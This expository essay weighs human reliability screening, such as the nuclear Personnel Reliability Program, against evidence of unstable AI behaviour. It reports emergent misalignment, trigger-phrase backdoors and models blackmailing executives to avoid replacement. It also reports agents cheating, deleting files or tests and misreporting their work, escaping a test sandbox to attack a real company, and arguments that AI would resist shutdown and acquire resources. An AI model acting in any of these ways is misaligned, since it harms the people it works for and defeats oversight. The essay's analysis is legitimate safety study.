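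Testing every pilot more thoroughly would not solve the problem either. Suppose one pilot in 100,000 would deliberately crash a plane, and a psychiatric test caught nine out of ten of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest. It would flag about a thousand safe pilots for each dangerous one. Most of the specialists the BEA consulted opposed extensive psychiatric testing for all pilots. They added that some disorders show no signs between crises, and that patients can pretend to be well. The BEA preferred closer attention to pilots with a known history of mental illness.

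### Screening people for nuclear work

The United States has a more demanding system for people who work with its nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense sets the rules in a manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022), and the Air Force has its own supplement, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024).

The screening someone needs depends first on whether their post gives them access to the weapons, and then on whether they have technical knowledge of them. Members of a missile crew have both, so their posts are "critical". A crane operator who moves weapons without that knowledge has a "controlled" post, with a slightly lower standard of security clearance. Clerks and cooks with no access need no certification.

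Someone joining a missile crew needs a recent security investigation and a drug test. Medical staff review the candidate's health records, and a certifying official reads the personnel file, interviews the candidate in person and makes the decision. The official looks for dependability, emotional stability, sound judgement and a positive attitude to nuclear duty, as well as technical skill. People in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025).

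Grounds for automatic disqualification include a severe substance use disorder, drug dealing, any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks, failure to complete treatment for an alcohol disorder, and loss of a security clearance or of the certifying official's confidence. Schizophrenia and depression are not among them. For mental disorders that don't involve substances, the official judges each case and may accept a professional's recent opinion that the condition is under control and unlikely to return. Debts, dishonesty and misuse of computers can also count against a candidate. The rules are mostly about conduct and are stricter about substance misuse than about mental illness, which broadly fits the research on violence.

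After certification, the official must observe each person's behaviour often, and everyone in the programme must report anything that might affect their own or a colleague's reliability. Medical staff tell the official when treatment or medication could impair someone's work. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. If anyone suspects that a crew member is suicidal, the official suspends the crew member until a mental health assessment is complete. A suspension can last up to a year. People who lose their certification receive written reasons and can later seek reinstatement. Someone with an alcohol disorder, for example, may return after intensive treatment and a year of aftercare. People have less reason to hide a problem when admitting it need not end their career.

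A rule requiring medical staff to report their concerns might have grounded the Germanwings co-pilot, but he could still have gone to a private doctor and said nothing at work. It is also hard to know how well the nuclear programme works, because each service reports every year how many people it has certified and removed, but nobody can count how many of those removed would have done harm.

The programme partly supports step 4 of the argument, which treats a capable machine as a hazard until someone shows otherwise. The Department of Defense certifies only people who have demonstrated their reliability, but it requires this because their posts give them access to the weapons. A brilliant and erratic cook without that access faces no such test. Governments also vet people who handle only secrets, because disclosing a secret can do harm. Human practice therefore supports a heavy burden of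 proof for an AI connected to dangerous equipment, and perhaps for one that holds dangerous knowledge, but not for every capable mind.

### What screening relies on

These measures work as well as they do because of facts about people that we usually take for granted. Similar measures could offer similar protection against a machine only if each of those facts also held for the machine or had a substitute.

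Because people have similar minds, an interviewer can recognise fear, resentment or exhaustion from experience, and can reasonably expect someone who has been careful for ten years to be careful next week. Even so, the pilots who flew with the Germanwings co-pilot noticed nothing wrong. For a machine, we would need to know whether a calm, sensible answer indicates anything like what it would in a person, and whether good behaviour in tests carries over to real use.

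Screeners also know roughly how often people go wrong and what makes this more likely. Fazel and colleagues compared thousands of patients with more than a million other people, which is how we know that substance misuse matters so much. There is still little data on people for very rare events such as deliberate crashes. With AI models, one version's record also may not predict how the next will behave.

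Having a body makes a person easier to check and stop. An airline can drug-test crew members, observe them, and have a guard keep them out of the building if they are suspended. Most people also have a strong reason not to crash their own plane, because they would probably die. Developers would need to inspect other things in a machine and find another way to block its access.

Fear of losing a job or going to prison keeps many people honest. It does little to deter someone who intends to die, and as the 1,200 pilots show, it can encourage concealment. A machine might have nothing to lose. If it did respond to penalties, its developers would have to find out whether it had learned to behave well or only to avoid detection.

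Finally, a person can be in only one place at a time. The co-pilot could crash only one plane, and grounding him would have removed the danger he posed. A second person can also act as an independent check. The nuclear programme doesn't allow two people with only interim certification to form a two-person team. Copies of a single AI model could hold thousands of sensitive posts at once. A fault in one copy might be present in all of them, so a second copy would be a poor check on the first.

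## Unstable behaviour in AI systems

An AI model's behaviour can shift from acceptable to harmful when someone retrains it, when it meets a situation unlike those in its tests, or during a long conversation. Of these, only retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers on which its behaviour depends. Researchers have produced examples of all three, but they disagree about how much we can infer from them about ordinary use.

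### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example of a shift in behaviour after retraining. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI's place in society.

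The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But it also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humanity or offering users dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in January 2026.

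In the control conditions, GPT-4o stayed normal after fine-tuning on secure code instead. It also stayed normal when the training examples contained the same insecure code but users had asked for insecure code to use in a security class. Exposure to insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the change. The change seems to have happened because the original replies would have harmed a user who trusted them.

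In a further version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The broad misconduct then appeared with the phrase and was almost absent without it. Of these results, this one comes closest to instability in the sense used here, because the model's good behaviour would have given a tester who did not know the phrase no warning of the misconduct.

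OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and extended it beyond code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), they generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

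Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for developers because subtle errors are harder to find in a large dataset. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so fine-tuning on bad advice must do more than weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes the same kind of experiment on OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose weights are public. More than 95% of its answers were aligned before the extra training, but more than 40% were misaligned after it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Questions about safety and harm usually led to the most misconduct, though questions about everyday relationships also led to some.

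Even a badly affected model can give many acceptable answers. If one answer in five is misaligned and the answers are independent, someone who asks two questions has a 64% chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

Wang and colleagues explain the spread by the characters that a model learns to imitate. A language model first learns to predict human writing, which includes the words of villains, cynics and con artists as well as those of helpful experts. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including the model's tendency to imitate a character who would give it. Such a character would also do other bad things, so the model's behaviour changes on subjects that the new examples never covered.

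To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns that people can try to interpret. They compared about 2.1 million patterns before and after fine-tuning. One pattern that had become more active usually responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. When they weakened it in the misaligned copies, misalignment fell. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they show that changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour.

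In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This is another sign that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow training can cause misalignment but describes the effect as considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. Wang and colleagues had found that a misaligned model recovers very quickly, with about 120 examples of secure code reducing misalignment to 0.1%. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage*, recovery also looked almost immediate at first, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

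*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but its cause as still contested. It also cites evidence that scores change substantially when different AI judges mark the same answers, and that the usual score does not distinguish a misaligned model from one that has become less capable. The evidence that the effect exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size.

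These experiments give some support to Amodei's suggestion that training could produce personalities we would call unstable in a person. A mechanic who learned to cheat customers would not normally start recommending bank robbery, so a model's faults may spread in ways we would not expect from our experience of people. But the researchers chose the bad examples on purpose. For the same thing to happen by accident, errors would have to make up a fairly large share of the training data. In the mixtures Wang and colleagues tried, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. They also warn that an attacker could slip bad examples into the data.

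### Models in simulated companies

*Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is the best-known study of how models' behaviour changes with the situation, without retraining. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated jobs at fictional companies, where each model could read the company's email and send messages without approval. Each model typically had a harmless business goal, then found messages showing that the company planned to replace it or had adopted a conflicting goal. In one scenario, the messages also revealed that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair.

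Models from every developer tested behaved harmfully in at least some runs, for example by blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents. In the main blackmail comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

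Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The compromising message was conveniently placed, the deadline was close and the models had few other ways to protect their goals. Anthropic acknowledged this, and said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96% therefore measures how often blackmail occurred under test conditions, not how often an office assistant would blackmail someone in real use.

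Another possibility is that the models treated the scenario as fiction and simply continued the story. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the reasoning that Claude Opus 4 wrote before acting. The model blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which it had written that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it had written that it was being tested. We would expect the opposite if it misbehaved only because it thought nothing was at stake. A model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what drives its behaviour, but if it does here, the result also means that tests can make a model look safer than it is.

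In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get a better score (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). This was a different kind of misconduct from blackmail, but the victim was a real company, which weakens the objection that AI systems behave harmfully only when researchers script it.

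### Drift in long conversations

A model can also move away from its usual character without new training or a dramatic dilemma. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three models with public weights, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. The researchers had the models play 275 characters and recorded the internal activity for each. This activity varied mainly with how much the character resembled a helpful assistant. Consultants and analysts were near the assistant end of this scale, and ghosts and hermits were near the other.

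The researchers then tracked the models' positions on the scale through long simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about programming, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. The further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to respond harmfully. Emotionally vulnerable users often set off the drift, and they are also among the people flattery is most likely to hurt.

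The researchers reduced the problem by keeping the relevant internal activity within its normal range. In 1,100 attempts to make the models misbehave by giving them a different character, this cut harmful responses by roughly half with little loss of ability. The models were fairly small by the standards of late 2026, and an AI played the users, so the figures may not apply to today's leading systems.

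Drift looks more like human instability than emergent misalignment does, since it builds up gradually and depends on who the model is talking to and what about. But a new conversation with the same model starts from its usual character again, unless the system carries over memories of the old one.

### How often agents cheat

Blackmail is too rare in ordinary work to be a useful measure of misconduct, but cheating is much more common. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

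Faisal gives results for the models at both ends of the ranking. The table converts three of these results into expected numbers of runs. The last column assumes that each run is independent and has the same chance of cheating.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Expected in 1,000 runs | Chance of at least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8 | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 41 | 98% |
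| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 628 | almost 100% |

The best model is about 80 times less likely to cheat than the worst, but a company that gave the best model 100 similar tasks would still have more than a 50% chance of at least one incident. The estimates are also rough. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same score as Claude Fable 5.2, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Other tests have produced very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security firm Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. When the models were not warned against cheating, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved it. Detailed rules and a threat of automatic failure cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after a warning. Because the models' conduct changes this much with the wording of the instructions,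 it is hard to summarise in one number.

How much cheating is found also depends on who looks for it and how. Kouremetis points out that NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from a well-known cybersecurity test. NIST warned that its figures showed what its tool had detected and were not an absolute claim about any model. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds loopholes into the tasks so that a computer can automatically detect when an agent has used one.

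Records of real work avoid some of the artificiality. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions (roughly 170), and severe cases of evading monitoring were about as common. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to update and then reported that the tests were finished.

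### What cheating reveals about graver conduct

Many people treat small dishonesty as a sign of worse to come, and Cawley (2026) reports the same view of AI in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent that deletes another team's file has shown that it will damage something valuable to complete an errand, but not that it would harm anyone for its own purposes or take the same shortcut if a life depended on the file.

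Experiments on training suggest some connection between cheating and more serious misconduct. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. But it scored 0% on their main test for broad misalignment, so it had not become a model that would, for example, recommend robbing banks. Faisal also describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. These findings concern models that were rewarded for cheating during training, and they do not show how much more dangerous a model with a 4.1% score is than one with 0.8%.

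A model can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another, so a low score on one test doesn't show that it behaves well in general. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models in Gray Swan's test, but they were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

The rate of cheating also doesn't measure how much harm each instance does. Eight incidents by a powerful agent with wide access could easily be worse than 628 by a weak one doing trivial work. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. It defined cheating as any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when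 asked. The institute warned that the consequences could grow even if the rate stayed the same, because more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage.

### Copies, triggers and repeated tests

Aviation's 1% rule relies on a second pilot. If each pilot has a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. Two copies of one AI model have the same weights and so the same weaknesses. If a misleading instrument reading makes one copy fail, it may well make the other fail too, and the chance of a joint failure could be close to 1% rather than 0.01%. Copies can give different answers, because most systems choose their words partly at random, but this does little to help with a fault that affects nearly every answer.

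According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI that only imitated human ways of thinking could still become superhuman through advantages such as running many instances in parallel. Running many instances also multiplies misconduct. In the Hugging Face incident, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

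Using a different model as the check should help unless both models have the same fault, which may happen if one learned from the other. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes experiments in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers and researchers removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Another model still became misaligned after training on the rest. The effect depended on the two models having the same or a closely matched starting point, so a model from an unrelated developer should be a safer choice. But models that aren't copies of each other can still share a fault, since all five models that the AI Security Institute tested cheated.

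A second difference from people is that an outsider can often set off a failure on purpose. An attacker can try a thousand sentences on an AI model, have it forget each one, and find one that works reliably. Someone trying to make a colleague lose his temper could do neither. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke through their safeguards in 2.8% of attempts. The most resistant model's safeguards failed in only 0.3%. At that rate, if the attempts were independent, 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. An attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

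Shared faults and deliberate triggers make an unstable model more hazardous than an unstable person of similar ability, but the model is easier to manage because developers can test it repeatedly. They can put it through the same crisis 3,000 times, which is impossible with a candidate for nuclear work. If the model behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, developers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in that test is below one in 1,000.

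Developers can also look for signs of misalignment inside the model. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona pattern became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers still showed no misalignment. The Germanwings co-pilot's employers had no comparable signal. Developers who find a fault can also retrain the model and replace every copy they control, whereas treating one pilot does not help other pilots.

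However, the 3,000 clean runs cover only the situations in the test. They would not reveal a trigger phrase that the testers never tried, and they would be misleading if the model behaved better whenever it recognised a test. Retraining can also introduce new faults, which is how researchers discovered emergent misalignment. Developers therefore need to test the repaired model again.

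## Whether danger requires designing successors or acquiring resources

An AI can hurt people badly without designing successors or acquiring resources, though either step would make the harm larger and harder to stop. Some critics think an AI that did neither could do little serious harm, partly because people can switch off, repair or replace a machine that misbehaves.

### Good's argument

The best-known argument about successors comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" was bound to follow.

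The definition guarantees the first of these improvements, because anything that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines, but it doesn't guarantee an explosion. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the example of a system whose gain in each generation is half the previous gain. If it started at 100 on some scale of intelligence and gained 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, it could keep improving forever without passing 200.

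Each improvement makes the machine better at finding the next one, but the next one may also be harder to find. Good's conclusion therefore depends on which effect is larger.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Economists have studied the same race in other kinds of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard model of innovation to AI. The model tracks algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train an AI system to a given level.

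Suppose the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. The important quantity is then an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If efficiency is A and the elasticity is a constant e, the amount added to A each month is proportional to A^e. The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(e − 1), so it rises with A if e is above 1 and falls if e is below 1. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took a year.

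| Elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the bottom row, the doublings come so quickly that the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months. No real quantity can do that, so the elasticity would have to fall at some point.

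The elasticity is the sum of two parts. The first is the effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones, leaving aside any help from AI. It is usually below 1 because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The second part comes from AI's help with research, since better algorithms produce more capable models, which can do more of the work. Good's explosion requires the sum to stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even an AI able to do all of its developers' research might not meet this condition.

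Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to meeting this condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while the people and computing power devoted to research have grown at about the same rate. The process would therefore sustain itself if tripling efficiency made AI models useful enough to triple the research effort, with no extra people or chips. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so each point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, a year's gains in efficiency would not quite double the research effort.

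On this estimate, AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026. But the estimate is very rough, because AI companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run AI researchers, and engineers can misjudge how much faster they work. The 9% is also an average since coding agents launched, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising.

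They add that an acceleration could be narrow. A computer can easily check whether a new algorithm makes training cheaper, so AI models might become extremely good at improving algorithms without improving as much at work that is harder to check. Such a model would be very valuable to its developer, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at deceiving people or planning a crime.

### Thorstad's objections

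The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts only that their intelligence would then grow as fast, and for as long, as the claim requires.

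He first points out how extraordinary that growth would be. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. World population seemed to follow a similar curve for much of the twentieth century. A famous 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

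Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the United States, each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies put far more money and people into the work. Thorstad thinks that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

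Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers made nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in one version of their model, which produces "growth spurts" that begin quickly and then stall. For example, a program that already uses half a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. Outside the computer, people still have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all these processes thousands of times faster overnight.

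Finally, he objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power led only to linear gains in performance.

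This objection is weaker than the others because it depends on the choice of scale. In the usual chess rating system, gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no natural unit, so we can't say how fast it is growing until we choose a measure. Thorstad could fairly answer that this is a problem for people who predict explosive growth, since they need a measure on which the prediction is both true and alarming.

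The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion by claiming that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer.

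These objections seriously weaken the case for a machine that surpasses people as far as people surpass mice, but they do much less to rule out a smaller jump. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophers' criticisms, similarly treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change models' abilities enough to matter for safety. A machine could beat its owners to finding a flaw in a bank's software without being a thousand times more intelligent than they are.

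### Automated AI research in late 2026

AI models already do much of the work of improving AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) collects recent evidence of this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 during one summer.

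OpenAI's figure measures use rather than results, and a task that Claude "leads" may still need a lot of human help. METR's conclusion is more informative because it concerns the pace of progress and comes from outsiders. But it covers only well-scoped tasks, which are the ones AI models do best.

Patel, a podcaster, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that this was most of a decade away. He changed his mind because of progress in mathematics, including an AI that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He accepts that AI has mostly solved problems that people had already posed, and has shown little sign of opening new fields. He thinks this matters less for AI research, because developers care more about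 whether a method works than about why.

Patel's main example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented it two years earlier. If researchers often miss discoveries that are within reach, a tireless machine that knows every neighbouring field could make a great many of them quickly. This is compatible with Thorstad's picture of the pond, since the machine might catch all the overlooked fish and then find the rest as hard to catch as anyone else would. The disagreement is about how many discoveries people have overlooked.

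In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees with sceptics that current models lack some basic abilities to learn, and that this makes them less productive at ordinary jobs. He still expects them to automate AI research first.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he considered a scenario in which better AI uses a fixed stock of chips and data so much more effectively that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. He put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to Patel's summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence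 powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that society needs a plan in either case. They disagree about how long the feedback would last before it faded. Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so both are extrapolating from laboratories that still employ people.

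None of these forecasts requires an AI to want a successor, because developers use their current models to build better ones. If danger requires successors, as the critic says, people are already producing them as fast as they can. This work could also carry faults from one generation to the next. In the experiments on hidden signals, a model passed on its misalignment through number sequences that looked harmless.

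### Danger from a machine that never improves itself

The machine learning researcher Victoria Krakovna was tired of people dismissing AI safety because they thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), she wrote that she thought an explosion was relatively likely, but that general AI would threaten humanity's existence even if an explosion were impossible.

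One of Krakovna's examples shows how little a system needs to surprise its makers. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to produce an oscillator on a configurable circuit board. An oscillator generates a regular electrical signal. The program instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. It had not designed a successor, and building a radio was not its goal. It passed the test in a way its makers hadn't thought of, much as the AI in the waterworks example found the gap in the laboratory's timetable. Krakovna expected the unintended results of a more powerful and less transparent system to be far worse.

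She gave other reasons for concern. It is hard to write down everything people care about, and a system that optimises an incomplete list may push whatever is missing to an extreme. A car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible would ignore speed limits and pedestrians. A system might also understand human values perfectly and not adopt them, just as people understand roughly what evolution shaped them to do and still eat sugar for pleasure. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build the most powerful AI they can, and institutions respond slowly even to changes that take months or years.

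Krakovna also predicted that many researchers would be tempted to connect advanced AI to the internet because keeping it offline is inconvenient. Developers now routinely give their agents internet access, because much of the work customers want done is online.

In an essay on Nintil, José Luis Ricón tries more systematically to explain the danger without relying on successors. He had noticed that people often reject stories of AI catastrophe because they rely on what sounds like science fiction. He therefore assumes that the AI starts out close to the best that anyone can build, that no scientific discovery will give it radically new powers, and that it can manipulate people no better than the most skilled human con artist. Its advantages are speed, an excellent memory and superior planning. He suggests imagining a system that can do any mental task a living person can, but a hundred times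 faster.

Ricón concludes that such a system could still be very dangerous. It would probably begin by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet, and would later need some way to give orders to people or to build robots. He also points out that the outcome of such a conflict isn't fixed in advance, which many discussions of AI risk leave out. Better computer security, for instance, would make hacking harder for any AI, whatever its goals.

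Ricón assumes the harmful goal of making Earth uninhabitable, so his essay shows only that a capable agent with a terrible goal doesn't need to improve itself to be dangerous. He also expects the system to at least protect itself and acquire resources, so his scenarios depend heavily on resource acquisition, the second supposed requirement for danger.

### Hawkins on self-replication

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist who studies how the cortex produces intelligence, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins* that intelligence is "not risky at all" and that the danger lies in self-replication. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world and compares it to a map, which can help someone do good or harm but has no intentions and does nothing until somebody uses it. He had said much the same at a conference years earlier, according to a news summary that Steve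 Jurvetson posted in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*.

His main example is viruses. They have no intelligence, but an engineered virus could kill an enormous number of people because each copy makes more copies. He doesn't expect anyone to build a machine that could copy itself in the next hundred years, because it would have to find raw materials, generate energy and run an entire supply chain without human help. He still advises people never to create a self-replicating system. He also worries about people using AI badly, and denies only that AI would develop purposes of its own and threaten humanity's survival.

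Hawkins is right that replication can turn a small hazard into a large one and that it doesn't require intelligence. Computer worms, which have no intelligence, have copied themselves between machines since the 1980s. But replication and intelligence are harder to separate than he suggests. Engineering a virus takes intelligence, which an AI could supply. A worm can normally use only the security flaws its programmer knew about, whereas an intelligent program could look for new ones.

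Copying an AI model also doesn't require a factory, because the model is a large computer file that anyone with access can copy in the time it takes to move the data. Krakovna warned that an AI with internet access might hack thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, which could make it difficult or impossible to shut down. The main obstacle is hardware, since a copy does nothing unless it can be run, and leading models run on expensive specialised chips. To spread, a model would therefore have to steal computing power, pay for it or persuade somebody to provide it.

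People make most copies of AI models, because customers pay companies to run many copies of a popular one. A ban on self-replicating AI would be sensible, but it would do nothing about the faults those copies share.

### Why many goals make the same things useful

The usual argument that AI would try to acquire resources rests on instrumental convergence. Suppose one AI has the goal of curing malaria, another of proving theorems, and a third of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, like the mind in Bostrom's example. All three could do more with extra computing power and money. All three would also fail if somebody switched them off too early, so each has a reason to prevent that, even if it places no value on its own existence.

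In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro predicted that, without special precautions, an advanced AI would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. It would do so even if nobody had programmed it to, "because of the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems". Bostrom made the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. He claimed that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

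Bostrom's list includes becoming more intelligent, a goal that connects acquiring resources with designing successors. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) argues that the more an AI improves itself, the more likely it is to achieve its goals, so almost any advanced AI would have a reason to start the process that Good described. An AI that cannot improve itself directly may still seek chips and money that would help somebody else improve it.

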